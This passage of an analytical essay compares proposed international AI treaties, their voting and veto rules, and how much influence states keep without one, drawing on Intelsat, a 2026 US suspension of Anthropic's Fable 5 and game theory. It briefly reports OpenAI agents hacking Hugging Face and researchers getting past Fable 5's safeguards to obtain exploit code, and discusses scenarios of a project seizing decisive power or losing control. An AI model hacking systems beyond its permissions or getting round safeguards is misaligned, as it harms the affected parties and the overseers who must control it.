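Some critics are suspicious because the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were among those who asked the Security Council for international standards. Opponents of regulation have long argued that established companies welcome rules that newcomers can't afford. A $10 million annual audit takes 0.02 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion a year, but 20 per cent of the revenue of one that earns $50 million.

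A ceiling on training could protect established companies even more. Under MIRI's draft, a company that already owned a model above the ceiling could keep selling it, while a newcomer could not lawfully train one of the same size. Citizens who wanted an alternative to today's few suppliers would have to wait until the treaty's members relaxed the limit.

Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that the "biggest risk" was the unequal distribution of powerful AI, including between a few companies and everyone else. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) reports that he also warned against decisions driven by fear and recommended open-source models, which anyone can use and adapt. His company hosts such models, so he has a commercial interest too. But he also asked for stronger standards on monitoring and disclosing incidents,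 which a treaty could include without capping training.

Leading companies would seem to have little reason to want a treaty as strict as MIRI's. It would forbid them to build the next generation of models, on which much of their value to investors presumably depends, and Scher and colleagues expect it to impose costs on industry and financial markets. The company leaders asked for much milder measures. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed common standards for testing and "narrow" agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Companies that already test their models extensively could meet such standards fairly cheaply, so it is more reasonable to suspect self-interest in a call for testing standards than in a call for a halt.

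The industry doesn't consistently ask for rules, either. In early September, AI executives joined the US government in asking the G20 countries not to regulate AI, according to TechRadar's *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI*. And the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, wants binding international rules because he distrusts the companies. Yeni Şafak's *Tech chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reports that he told the Council governments should not accept the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race.

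In New Delhi, Kratsios said that a focus on safety "entrenches incumbents". But Lima-Strong reports that a month earlier he told Congress that a "patchwork" of state laws favours "deep-pocketed" technology companies, because they can best afford to comply with many sets of rules. By that reasoning, nearly 200 national AI laws would also favour them, and small companies would be better off with one simple international standard. Whether a treaty protects the largest companies depends mainly on what it requires and whom it exempts. A central body might also favour them, because it would need experts whom they train and employ.

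### Benefits that people would have chosen

A treaty that holds back dangerous AI also holds back some useful AI, and people who would have accepted the danger for the benefits lose that choice. Kratsios compared AI to nuclear power, which he called a foundation for abundance that the world left unrealized for decades. The comparison counts less against treaties than it seems to, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty expressly protects the peaceful use of nuclear energy, and the high cost of reactors and domestic opposition held nuclear power back much more than the treaty did.

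Medicine is the most persuasive example. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion column, welcomes the White House accord partly because it avoids stalling American development while China continues. The column cites recent AI results in mathematics as a sign of what the technology could do for science. But it also calls on companies to stop racing towards AI that improves itself and to devote at least 75 per cent of their computing power to serving users. It therefore supports restraint, but through a domestic accord rather than an international one.

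Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would mean losing some benefits. They would reduce the loss by keeping existing models in use and permitting specialized systems, such as self-driving cars. This would preserve many applications, but people would still forgo any cures that only a more capable general system could find.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the size of that loss. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. If more capable AI would have prevented a tenth of these deaths, a ten-year halt costs 10 million lives. With a world population of 8 billion, the halt saves more lives than it costs, on average, if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about an eighth of a percentage point. If the same AI would have prevented half of all deaths from any cause, about 30 million a year, the halt would have to cut the risk by nearly 4 points. (Both figures leave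 out future generations, whose lives would strengthen the case for a halt.)

This objection applies to any treaty that limits capabilities, with or without a central body, but hardly at all to one that only requires states to report incidents. It also leaves out people who would refuse the danger but, without a treaty, have to live with it because others accept it. Townhall itself cites a September poll in which a majority of Americans, including Trump voters, favoured an immediate halt to developing superintelligence, and another in which 63 per cent believed that it could destroy humanity. Neither result shows how many would still want a halt if it delayed a treatment that they or their families needed.

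## The view that it depends on who votes and who is inspected

MIRI's draft treaty and the one that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would cap training at the same level, but they would give a country such as Kenya different voting rights. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China make the decisions and Kenya has no vote. Under the other, every member has one vote on overall policy. If 101 states joined, decisions took a simple majority, and each of the other members was as likely to vote yes as no, Kenya's vote would decide the outcome about 8 per cent of the time. Suppose again that a joint ban cuts the risk of catastrophe by 15 percentage points and a national ban cuts it by 1. Kenya's expected influence would then be 1.2 points under the book's treaty and zero under MIRI's.

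The contrast supports a third view, that an agreement mainly moves influence from some actors to others and that its terms determine who gains. Treaties typically give each member state one vote, according to *Voting rights in treaties* (Schouten, Balasubramaniam and Love, 2024), but powerful states often hold out for more. They may get a veto without the treaty using the word, and *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (2024) points out that anyone looking for a veto has to read the voting terms.

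### Four designs

MIRI wants a halt, but other proposals would let development continue. William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organization Forethought, wants a group of democracies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) together, a plan he sets out in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026). He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. Nick Bostrom, also a philosopher, would leave the work to companies and encourage foreigners to buy shares in them. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (2026), written by Daniel Stauffacher for the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, proposes a treaty that binds states only on the gravest dangers.

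| Design | Who votes | Who has a veto | Who faces inspection or limits | Who gets the technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | The United States and China | Each of the two | Every member | Members keep existing models and some specialized systems |
| MacAskill's project | Member countries, by investment | The United States; on major decisions, also any four of the nine founders | Members, and outsiders that want its benefits | Members, and cooperating outsiders on restricted terms |
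| Bostrom's open global investment | Shareholders, inside the company | The government of the company's home country | The company, under national law | Customers, unless the home government restricts sales |
| Stauffacher's three layers | Left to negotiation | Left to negotiation | Developers of the most powerful systems, in any country | Poorer countries get open models and shared computing |

The answers in a row can point in different directions. MIRI's draft is very unequal in its votes but fairly equal in its inspections, because American and Chinese data centres would face the same checks as everyone else's. (The Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, exempts its five recognized nuclear powers from the inspections it requires of other members.)

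Voting rules also affect who can be inspected. The Executive Council in MIRI's draft treaty acts by unanimous consent, and it approves challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits that one member requests at another's sites. If the unanimity rule has no exceptions, China could block a visit that Japan requested to a Chinese data centre, and then block any finding that China had broken the treaty. Japan could still impose sanctions, since the draft lets members act on credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence. But a poor country without a sizeable intelligence service would need the United States to take up its case.

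### How Intelsat's thresholds worked

MacAskill takes his voting rules from Intelsat, an organization that the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded in 1964 to run a global satellite communications system. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), each country's votes depended on its expected use of the system, which the founders estimated from telephone traffic. The United States started with just over 60 per cent of the votes, partly because long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, were included.

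With that share the United States could win any vote that needed only a majority. But fourteen kinds of important decision required the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the extra share needed fell to 8.5 per cent if the members had not agreed within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 per cent, and the Europeans about 31 per cent.

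If the United States wants to approve a launch and the Europeans vote as a bloc, Japan's vote makes no difference during the first 60 days. The Europeans alone can supply the 12.5 per cent needed, and without them Japan, Canada and Australia together cannot reach it.

If the Europeans still refuse on day 61, the United States can go ahead with the support of Japan, Canada and Australia, but it needs all three. Japan's vote therefore decides the matter when the Europeans refuse and Canada and Australia agree. If each of the four is as likely to agree as not, this happens one time in eight (1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2). Japan's influence on a launch that the United States supports has risen from zero to 12.5 per cent, although it has the same number of votes as before. The Europeans' influence has fallen from 100 per cent to 87.5 per cent, since they can no longer block the launch when the other three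 agree.

New members diluted the founders' shares, so Canada, Australia and Japan soon held less than 8.5 per cent between them, and the United States would have needed a further vote. In practice, Intelsat made most decisions unanimously. The thresholds probably mattered mainly as a threat, because everyone knew what the United States could do if the talks failed.

The original bargain did not last either. The United States had agreed to renegotiate later in return for early control, and from 1973 the new terms capped its vote at 40 per cent. In 2001 the members turned the satellite business into a private company. Governments had once voted on satellites and launches, but the intergovernmental body that remains, ITSO (2026), only oversees the public service obligations of the company's current owner, SES.

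### An American majority with limits

MacAskill compares his project with three alternatives. He thinks a project run by the United States alone would make it easier for one government to use AGI to establish a dictatorship, though an international one would be more bureaucratic and harder to protect from spies. Regulated private companies would spread power more widely and probably innovate more, but competition would leave them less time to deal with dangers. A project led by the UN would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but it would be harder to set up, require more concessions to authoritarian governments and risk stalemate in the Security Council.

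He is not confident in this ranking. All four options end with somebody building AGI, so a government that wants nobody to build it gains at most some power to slow the work down.

His nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that agree not to train frontier models themselves, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Countries would vote in proportion to their equity, and companies would have no vote.

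The United States would have enough votes to decide ordinary questions by itself. Major decisions, such as which values to build into the AI, when to deploy it and how to enforce the rules, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that this gives other countries real influence over a small number of decisions while the United States runs the project day to day. Allowing members to train large models outside the project is not on the list of major decisions, so the United States could apparently grant that permission by itself.

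The rule about founders matters more than the rule about votes. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and their shares dropped out of the count, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 per cent, and would meet the two-thirds test alone. It would still need the consent of five of the other eight founders. If each was equally likely to agree or refuse, New Zealand's consent would be decisive 27 per cent of the time, as would Germany's.

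Votes can't stop a government from seizing the data centres, half of which would be in the United States. MacAskill would therefore give the leaders of every founding country access to switches that shut the centres down. He would also encrypt the finished model and divide it among the founders, if technically possible, so that nobody could run it unless two-thirds of them agreed. If each government could use its switch alone, New Zealand would have far more power to stop the project than its vote gives it.

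Countries outside the founding group would get much less. MacAskill would divide half of the reserved 10 per cent equally among qualifying countries and half by population. If all 193 UN members qualified, a country of 5 million people would own about 0.03 per cent. That share would bring in roughly $290 million in a year when the project made a profit of $1 trillion, but the country would have almost no say in what the project built. China could join as an investor, but even if it bought the entire 23 per cent, it couldn't block a major decision that everyone else supported.

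MacAskill concedes that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to put some international limit on American control. Selling votes adds to the imbalance. Druschke and Nievas (2026), who built a database of more than 60 international organizations, found that voting power in the International Monetary Fund (IMF) costs low-income countries 26 times as much as it costs rich ones, relative to the size of their economies.

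He calls the arrangement interim, like Intelsat's, and proposes that members replace it within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. In 1964 everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the United States had reason to give up later influence in exchange for early control. Forethought's Intelsat study acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to do this with AI if it expects its lead to grow.

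### Shares in a company

In Bostrom's open global investment model, one or more companies would develop AGI under the law of their home country, probably the United States, and foreign citizens, pension funds and governments could buy shares. The home government would promise not to nationalize the companies or force foreigners to sell. The model requires no new international body. Bostrom thinks property law might restrain a government better than an untested treaty would, because powerful people in many countries would lose money if property law failed.

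Foreign owners would vote as shareholders, but some shares could carry more votes than others. In Bostrom's example, some shares have one vote and others have 1,000. If a company issued a billion of the first kind and 10 million of the second, holders of the second kind would own 1 per cent of the company but control 91 per cent of the votes. The home government could also overrule every shareholder by banning a product or its export.

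He argues that this would still be fairer than an American government project. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. If every American had an equal stake in a national project and nobody else had any, the coefficient for the world would be about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that the coefficient for worldwide ownership of company shares is lower, at 0.90 to 0.92.

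The comparison is reasonable for money, though the poorer half of humanity would own almost nothing in either case. It is less useful for judging political influence, because Americans can vote for the government that regulates the company even if they own no shares, while a Brazilian shareholder cannot. Bostrom replies that people in poor countries would have even less influence under most realistic alternatives, and that their governments or charities could invest on their behalf. He doubts that shares alone would currently persuade America's rivals to give up their own projects, so the race would continue under his model unless states added an arms control treaty.

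### Fewer binding rules

Under Stauffacher's proposal, states could outvote one another on fewer questions. The treaty's binding rules would cover loss of control over advanced AI and its misuse for biological, cyber or military harm. They would apply only to systems that took at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations to train, 100 to 1,000 times MIRI's ceiling, and that clearly surpassed earlier systems in tests. States would cooperate voluntarily on matters such as testing methods and incident reports, and each would keep full control of everything else, including its rules on content and data.

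A government that distrusts foreign majorities would have less to fear from such a treaty than from a broad one. But it would have to be careful about the threshold, because whoever can lower it can bring more systems under binding rules. Stauffacher would give the review to the UN's scientific panel, whose experts are not accountable to voters.

His precedent is the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators agreed on extra requirements for the banks whose failure would endanger the whole system and left most other banking rules to individual states. This is good evidence that states can jointly regulate just the most dangerous part of an industry, but weaker evidence for a treaty, because the international standards for those banks have no legal force until national authorities adopt them.

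Stauffacher thinks most countries will reject any binding rules that come without access to the technology, because those rules would look like an attempt to keep them behind. He says many countries have been left out so far, citing the 118 that are party to none of the major international AI governance initiatives.

The number comes from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), which counted the parties to seven initiatives from 2019 to 2024. The initiatives included the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the drafting group for the Council of Europe's convention and the declarations from the safety summits at Bletchley Park and in Seoul. The 118 absent countries included 48 of the 54 in the UN's African group and 44 of the 54 in its Asia-Pacific group, but none of the 29 in the Western group.

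The advisory body also found that only seven countries were party to all seven initiatives. The number could not have been higher, because one of the seven was a statement by the G7. The count left out regional initiatives and everything the UN had produced, including two General Assembly resolutions and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. It therefore measures participation in initiatives that rich countries mostly led, many of which produced only declarations.

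In July 2026, the Global Dialogue in Geneva became the first international AI forum where all 193 UN members had a seat, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. But the Dialogue cannot bind anyone, so a seat there gives a state much less influence than a vote in a body that can.

### When too many members can say no

The best reply to the view that design decides who gains influence is that a body may decide nothing if every important state has a veto, which is the obvious way to satisfy everyone. A share in its decisions would then give a state very little influence.

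Suppose nine states must all approve a ban that would cut the risk of catastrophe by 15 points. If each of the other eight is 90 per cent likely to agree, all eight agree 43 per cent of the time, and the ninth state's veto gives it 0.43 × 15 = 6.5 points of influence. If each is as likely to refuse as to agree, all eight agree only once in 256 times, and the veto gives the ninth state 0.06 points, far less than the 1 point it could have by acting alone.

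The UN Security Council is the usual example. Its decisions bind every UN member, but non-procedural ones need nine of fifteen votes and the support of all five permanent members. Van der Merwe and Hadshar, in *Research note on the UN Charter*, conclude that some veto was close to inevitable in 1945, because the US Congress insisted on one and the Soviet Union would then have needed one too. Within a few years the Soviet Union was using its veto on matters other than war and peace, such as membership applications, while the United States did not cast its first veto until 1970. Van der Merwe and Hadshar think obstruction by veto left the UN "pretty ineffectual" throughout the Cold War. Their conclusions are tentative because they rest on about 20 hours of research. The rivalry between the two powers might also have paralysed the Council under any rule.

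States find it very hard to take back a veto once they have granted it. By May 2026, 118 UN members supported a proposal that the Security Council's permanent members voluntarily restrain their vetoes in cases of mass atrocity. France is the only permanent member that has committed to doing so, according to WFM-IGP's *Reviving Article 109*.

Rose Hadshar (2026), in *Lit review of some international organisations*, describes the general trade-off between voting rules. Unanimity makes it easy to persuade states to join and comply, but hard to make decisions afterwards. Majority voting is quicker but deters states that expect to lose. Powerful states prefer weighted votes, which weaker states resent. Intelsat partly avoided this trade-off because its members usually agreed unanimously but knew that a lower threshold would apply to some decisions after 60 days. It achieved global coverage within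 five years.

How much harm deadlock does also depends on what is allowed by default. If a body must vote to forbid each dangerous system, deadlock leaves companies free to build those systems. Under MIRI's draft, the ban is already in force, so deadlock between the United States and China would keep it in place.

Even that ban would weaken unless its thresholds fell as training methods improved. MIRI's technical body could lower them, but either government could veto the change. In an emergency, its director could lower them alone, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it.

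## How much influence states and citizens have without an agreement

The worked examples so far assume that a state acting alone can cut the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point. The true figure could be much higher or lower, and it determines how good a treaty has to be before a state should sign it.

Estimates of how much influence states and citizens would keep without an agreement differ mainly because people expect AI to develop in different ways. Some think one developer will pull far ahead, and they expect nearly everyone else to lose the influence they have now. Others think many developers will stay close together and expect ordinary law and competition to preserve most of that influence.

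### The first developer as a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how almost every government could lose its influence without losing a war. If one project builds AGI and moves quickly from there to superintelligence, it may be able to decide what happens to everyone else. The argument rests on five assumptions:

1. The project can make its AI systems follow instructions, and its governing board has the final say over those instructions.
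2. AGI speeds up AI research so much that superintelligence soon follows.
3. Rapid progress lasts long enough to give the project an overwhelming lead.
4. The project can keep going without much help from outside suppliers or partners.
5. No government stops the project or catches up with it in time.

Such a project might automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army very quickly, disarm other military powers without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building superintelligence. It could hand power back, for instance by publishing its models, but only by choice. Other countries would keep their formal authority but have hardly any real influence.

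All five assumptions have to hold, so even modest doubts about each make the conclusion much less likely. If each is 90 per cent likely, given that the ones before it hold, the conclusion is 59 per cent likely. At 70 per cent each, it is 17 per cent likely. Forethought gives no such figures and presents the note as unfinished, but argues that current evidence can't rule out progress that is very fast, sustained and concentrated. Even a 17 per cent chance would be a large risk to the independence of nearly every state.

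The danger also depends on who runs the project. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to end up ruling the world, because its own government can monitor it and take it over by force. No one has comparable control over a great power's government, although other countries could threaten war or withhold components needed to make chips.

Nuclear weapons are the most obvious reason to doubt the fifth assumption. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) agrees that a decisive lead could replace today's system of independent states with a hierarchy. It reports the fear that advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. But it also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that such methods could be defeated by countermeasures that even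 superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others expect spies to steal any advantage before it becomes permanent. If these sceptics are right, a nuclear-armed state keeps some influence, though most states have no nuclear weapons.

If the first assumption is wrong and nobody can control a superintelligence, the winning government loses its influence along with everyone else. Rendall and colleagues point out that the AI might then be at the top of the hierarchy.

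### The Vassal's Wager

A government that can't win the AI race might instead support the country it expects to win. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, which summarizes a paper from the London AI company Conjecture, calls this the Vassal's Wager. The paper assumes that states do not coordinate to prevent dangerous AI, and that whoever has the best AI also improves it fastest. Under these assumptions, the leader's advantage grows until one country dominates the others, somebody loses control of the technology, or a country falling behind starts a war to stop the leader.

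An ally that bets on its patron in the AI race benefits only if the patron wins, keeps control of its AI and avoids a major war. Suppose, with invented figures, that the patron has a 60 per cent chance of winning, an 85 per cent chance of keeping control if it wins, and a 90 per cent chance of avoiding war if it does both. The bet then succeeds about 46 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.85 × 0.9). Even if the bet succeeds, the ally has no protection if its patron later violates its sovereignty, because it has nothing left to threaten the patron with.

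The wager looks less desperate if AI progress is slower. Chatham House describes how the United Arab Emirates used its money, energy and location to gain a place in the American data centre industry and access to advanced models, and calls the country "a valued partner, not a vassal state". The country had bargaining power because the United States still wanted what it could offer. In Conjecture's fast scenario, the winner could soon produce most of those things for itself.

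In its paper, Conjecture makes no firm prediction for the case in which AI stops improving before it can automate AI research. It still expects middle powers to lose diplomatic leverage if companies based in the superpowers automate much of their economies.

### When governments no longer need people's work

Citizens could lose influence even if no country won a race. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over those roles, companies and governments can prosper with less regard for what people want.

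This leverage could shrink as AI does more of the work. A strike by half of a country's workers would cut output by about half if people did all the work, but by about 10 per cent if AI did 80 per cent of it. Governments also depend on workers for taxes. Personal income taxes and social security contributions provide roughly half of tax revenue in rich countries, but a government that replaced them with taxes on a few AI companies would depend on those companies instead.

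Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence gradually, without any AI rebelling or anyone planning it. Each decision to replace people with AI might make sense to the company or ministry that made it. The losses could reinforce one another, since a company that grew rich from automation could spend more on lobbying, and a government that needed its citizens less would have less reason to resist that lobbying.

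Voting is the main reason to think that automating most work might have a smaller effect on citizens' influence. Retired people do little paid work, yet political parties in democracies compete for their support because they turn out to vote. Many governments with large oil revenues rely little on taxpayers and are autocratic, but Norway, which was a democracy long before it found oil, has remained one. An established democracy might therefore survive the automation of most work, while people in an autocracy might lose their only leverage.

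A treaty that capped training would not necessarily prevent any of this. If models already on sale could replace a large share of workers, companies could keep installing them under the cap.

### National laws and open models

States would arguably keep much influence without an agreement, partly because they already have powers over AI developers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, test a model itself, and order a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue, or $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion.

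The European Commission can't forbid a training run in California, so its influence there depends on how much developers want European customers. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) set out two opposing views of how far this influence extends. On one view, a company can sell the same model everywhere and write more documents for Europe, so European rules change little elsewhere. On the other, the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and making a separate version for each market would cost too much. The second view seems more plausible for safety training than for reports and disclosures.

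Few governments outside the United States and China have comparable powers. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer, counting the EU as one. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of four areas: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. But only 22 per cent of all provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated. Most prohibitions also applied to how an AI system is used, so officials could not act until someone had misused it.

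These figures describe the laws as of July 2026 and may soon be out of date. Kenya and Nigeria, for example, are drafting some of the most demanding duties for developers. But passing a law is easier than enforcing it against a foreign company. The analyst Anton Leicht, whom Schwab and colleagues cite as a sceptic, considers even the EU's enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile.

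American states are better placed to act because many of the developers are on their territory. California's Senate Bill 53, which applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue earns in about ten minutes. The law probably has more effect by informing the public than by deterring companies, and President Trump's order against state AI laws shows that the federal government might try to remove even that influence.

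Competition also limits what any one developer can impose. Some companies publish their models' parameters, and anyone with enough hardware can run and adapt these open-weight models. The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best of them were about four months behind the leading models. A country cut off by an American supplier could therefore switch to a slightly less advanced open-weight model, and nobody could take away copies it had already downloaded.

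That protects a government that wants access to AI, but not one that wants less of it. A parliament that bans a dangerous capability at home has even less effect on the world if anyone can download a model with that capability four months later.

Some companies have also slowed down without a treaty. OpenAI, for example, paused some of its training after its agents hacked Hugging Face. Such pauses hardly count as citizens' influence, because managers decided when to stop and could decide when to resume. Public anger or the threat of regulation may have affected those decisions, but voters could not require a pause.

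### The suspension of Fable 5

A US order in June 2026 tested these claims by suddenly cutting off access to two of the world's most capable models. Anthropic had released them on 9 June as versions of the same system. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, particularly for cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted partners, for defending their own systems.

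On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it as an order to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. More precisely, the letter required US permission before any foreign national could use them, according to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an American official confirmed the department had sent the letter.

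The letter didn't require Anthropic to cut off Americans. But the company disabled both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its other models remained available.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could use the models afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models | Fable 5: the public. Mythos 5: selected partners |
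| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricted access by foreign nationals | No customers |
| 26 June | The department exempted a list of trusted organizations | Mythos 5: the listed US organizations |
| 30 June | The department lifted the restrictions | No immediate change |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored access | Fable 5: the public. Mythos 5: approved partners |

Public users thus lost Fable 5 for about 19 days. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the listed organizations regained permission to use Mythos 5 after two weeks, and that this permission covered their foreign employees. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to more of its partners, including foreign ones.

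The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that every model it tested could write the same code, including its own smaller Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result. It nevertheless trained a new filter, which it said blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases.

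The episode supports the pessimists' view that foreigners have little say. A letter from one department cut off users in every other country within hours. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, but British users lost access along with everyone else. The order made no exception for allies, so governments that had chosen to rely on American technology were no better protected than others.

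*Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) had warned that dependent states could face restrictions on services and lose access to the most advanced capabilities. However, the US government gave security as its reason, and nothing suggests that it wanted concessions from other countries.

American citizens' influence was also indirect, through Congress, which had passed the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* identifies that law as the order's legal basis. Reddie considers it unsettled whether the law covers the use of a model over the internet when the model itself never leaves the country.

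Members of Congress questioned Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, at a July hearing after the restrictions had ended. He told them that other departments had not conducted a review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). Several members objected to the government making policy through private letters. The episode fits poorly with Kratsios's argument that elected representatives should write America's AI rules, although voters can still punish the administration that sent the letter.

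The optimists can point out that most users seem to have lost little. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, and customers could return to older models or switch to competitors' models. The loss was greater for organizations using Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered better than any other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. A hospital system or an army that had relied on one of these models for years would have suffered much more.

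The episode also fits Forethought's expectation that a government can control a company in its own territory. Anthropic, which investors had valued at $965 billion, obeyed within hours even though it disagreed. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the company agreed to work with the government on future releases and to report malicious activity in return for the restrictions being lifted. While Fable 5 was still unavailable, OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the need for safety testing but objected to the government "picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

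In June 2026, several companies therefore had models that could do what had worried the government, but a single government had legal authority over most of the leading models.

Chinese open-weight models make that control less complete, but in July Beijing was considering restrictions of its own. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reports that officials had discussed them with companies including Alibaba and ByteDance. Semafor's *China mulls curbing foreign access to its AI models* reports that the discussions included open models. People would still have the models they had already downloaded, but the four-month gap would widen if Chinese companies stopped publishing new ones.

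### When a lead becomes permanent

A four-month gap matters little at today's pace of progress. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's prediction that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade. At ten times today's pace, a country four months behind would lack technology that now takes 40 months to develop. It could still catch up if its progress sped up as much, but the leader would have more time to use its advantage.

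Whether followers accelerate too depends on how much a lead helps the leader get further ahead. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study (Sytsma 2026), models two economies competing over AGI. The leader can use better AI to speed up its research, learn from wider use how to improve its systems, and spend its higher income on more hardware. The follower catches up by imitating and investing.

Whether the gap grows or shrinks depends on which of these forces is stronger. In an example much simpler than Sytsma's model, suppose the leader's advantage adds 50 per cent to the gap each year. If imitation removes 30 per cent, the gap grows by 20 per cent a year and doubles in about four years. If imitation removes 70 per cent, the gap shrinks by 20 per cent a year and halves in about three years.

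Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions and found that a lead might or might not become permanent. An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, was enough to make a lead permanent, but wide use and reinvestment could do so without one. His model assumes that AGI can fully replace human labour and that nobody loses control of it, so it describes what could happen if the technology worked very well.

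Slow progress would not be enough to protect other states if one country dominated the use of AI and the hardware behind it. Fast progress would be less dangerous to them if several countries shared it, though it would leave less time to prevent accidents or wars. Other states would have the least influence if progress were fast and one government controlled the leading project.

This affects which treaties are worth signing. In the two-tier club of 17 states described earlier, an ordinary member had about 0.7 points of influence, less than the 1 point it had alone. But if it expects that 1 point to fall to 0.2 as the leaders pull ahead, joining becomes the better choice, even on unequal terms. Waiting for clearer evidence is also risky. In Sytsma's simulations, a follower achieved much more by acting while the gap was small, and once an intelligence explosion was under way, it could usually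 do little to stop it.

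## Whether rival states can hold each other to an agreement

Joining a treaty on unequal terms makes sense only if the other members keep it. The United States and China would each have to expect to gain more by complying than by cheating, and believe that the other expected the same. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when two rivals would meet these conditions.

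### Two games

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, describes two countries that can each pause work on more capable AI or advance. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, gives each country a value of 1 for survival and 4 for full strategic control. If both pause or both race, they expect to share control equally. Pausing costs a country 0.2 and advancing costs 0.8. The risk of a catastrophe that destroys everything of value is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. A country can then end up with one of four results:

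- Both pause: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- It advances and the other doesn't respond (a successful breakout): 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- Both race: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- It waits while the other advances: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

In the table, the first number in each pair is country A's result and the second is country B's.

| | B pauses | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
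| A advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

If state B pauses, state A gets a payoff of 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If B advances, A gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. A therefore does better by advancing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both advance and get 1.0, when they could each have had 2.5 by pausing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is also the structure of Schelling's game about promises.

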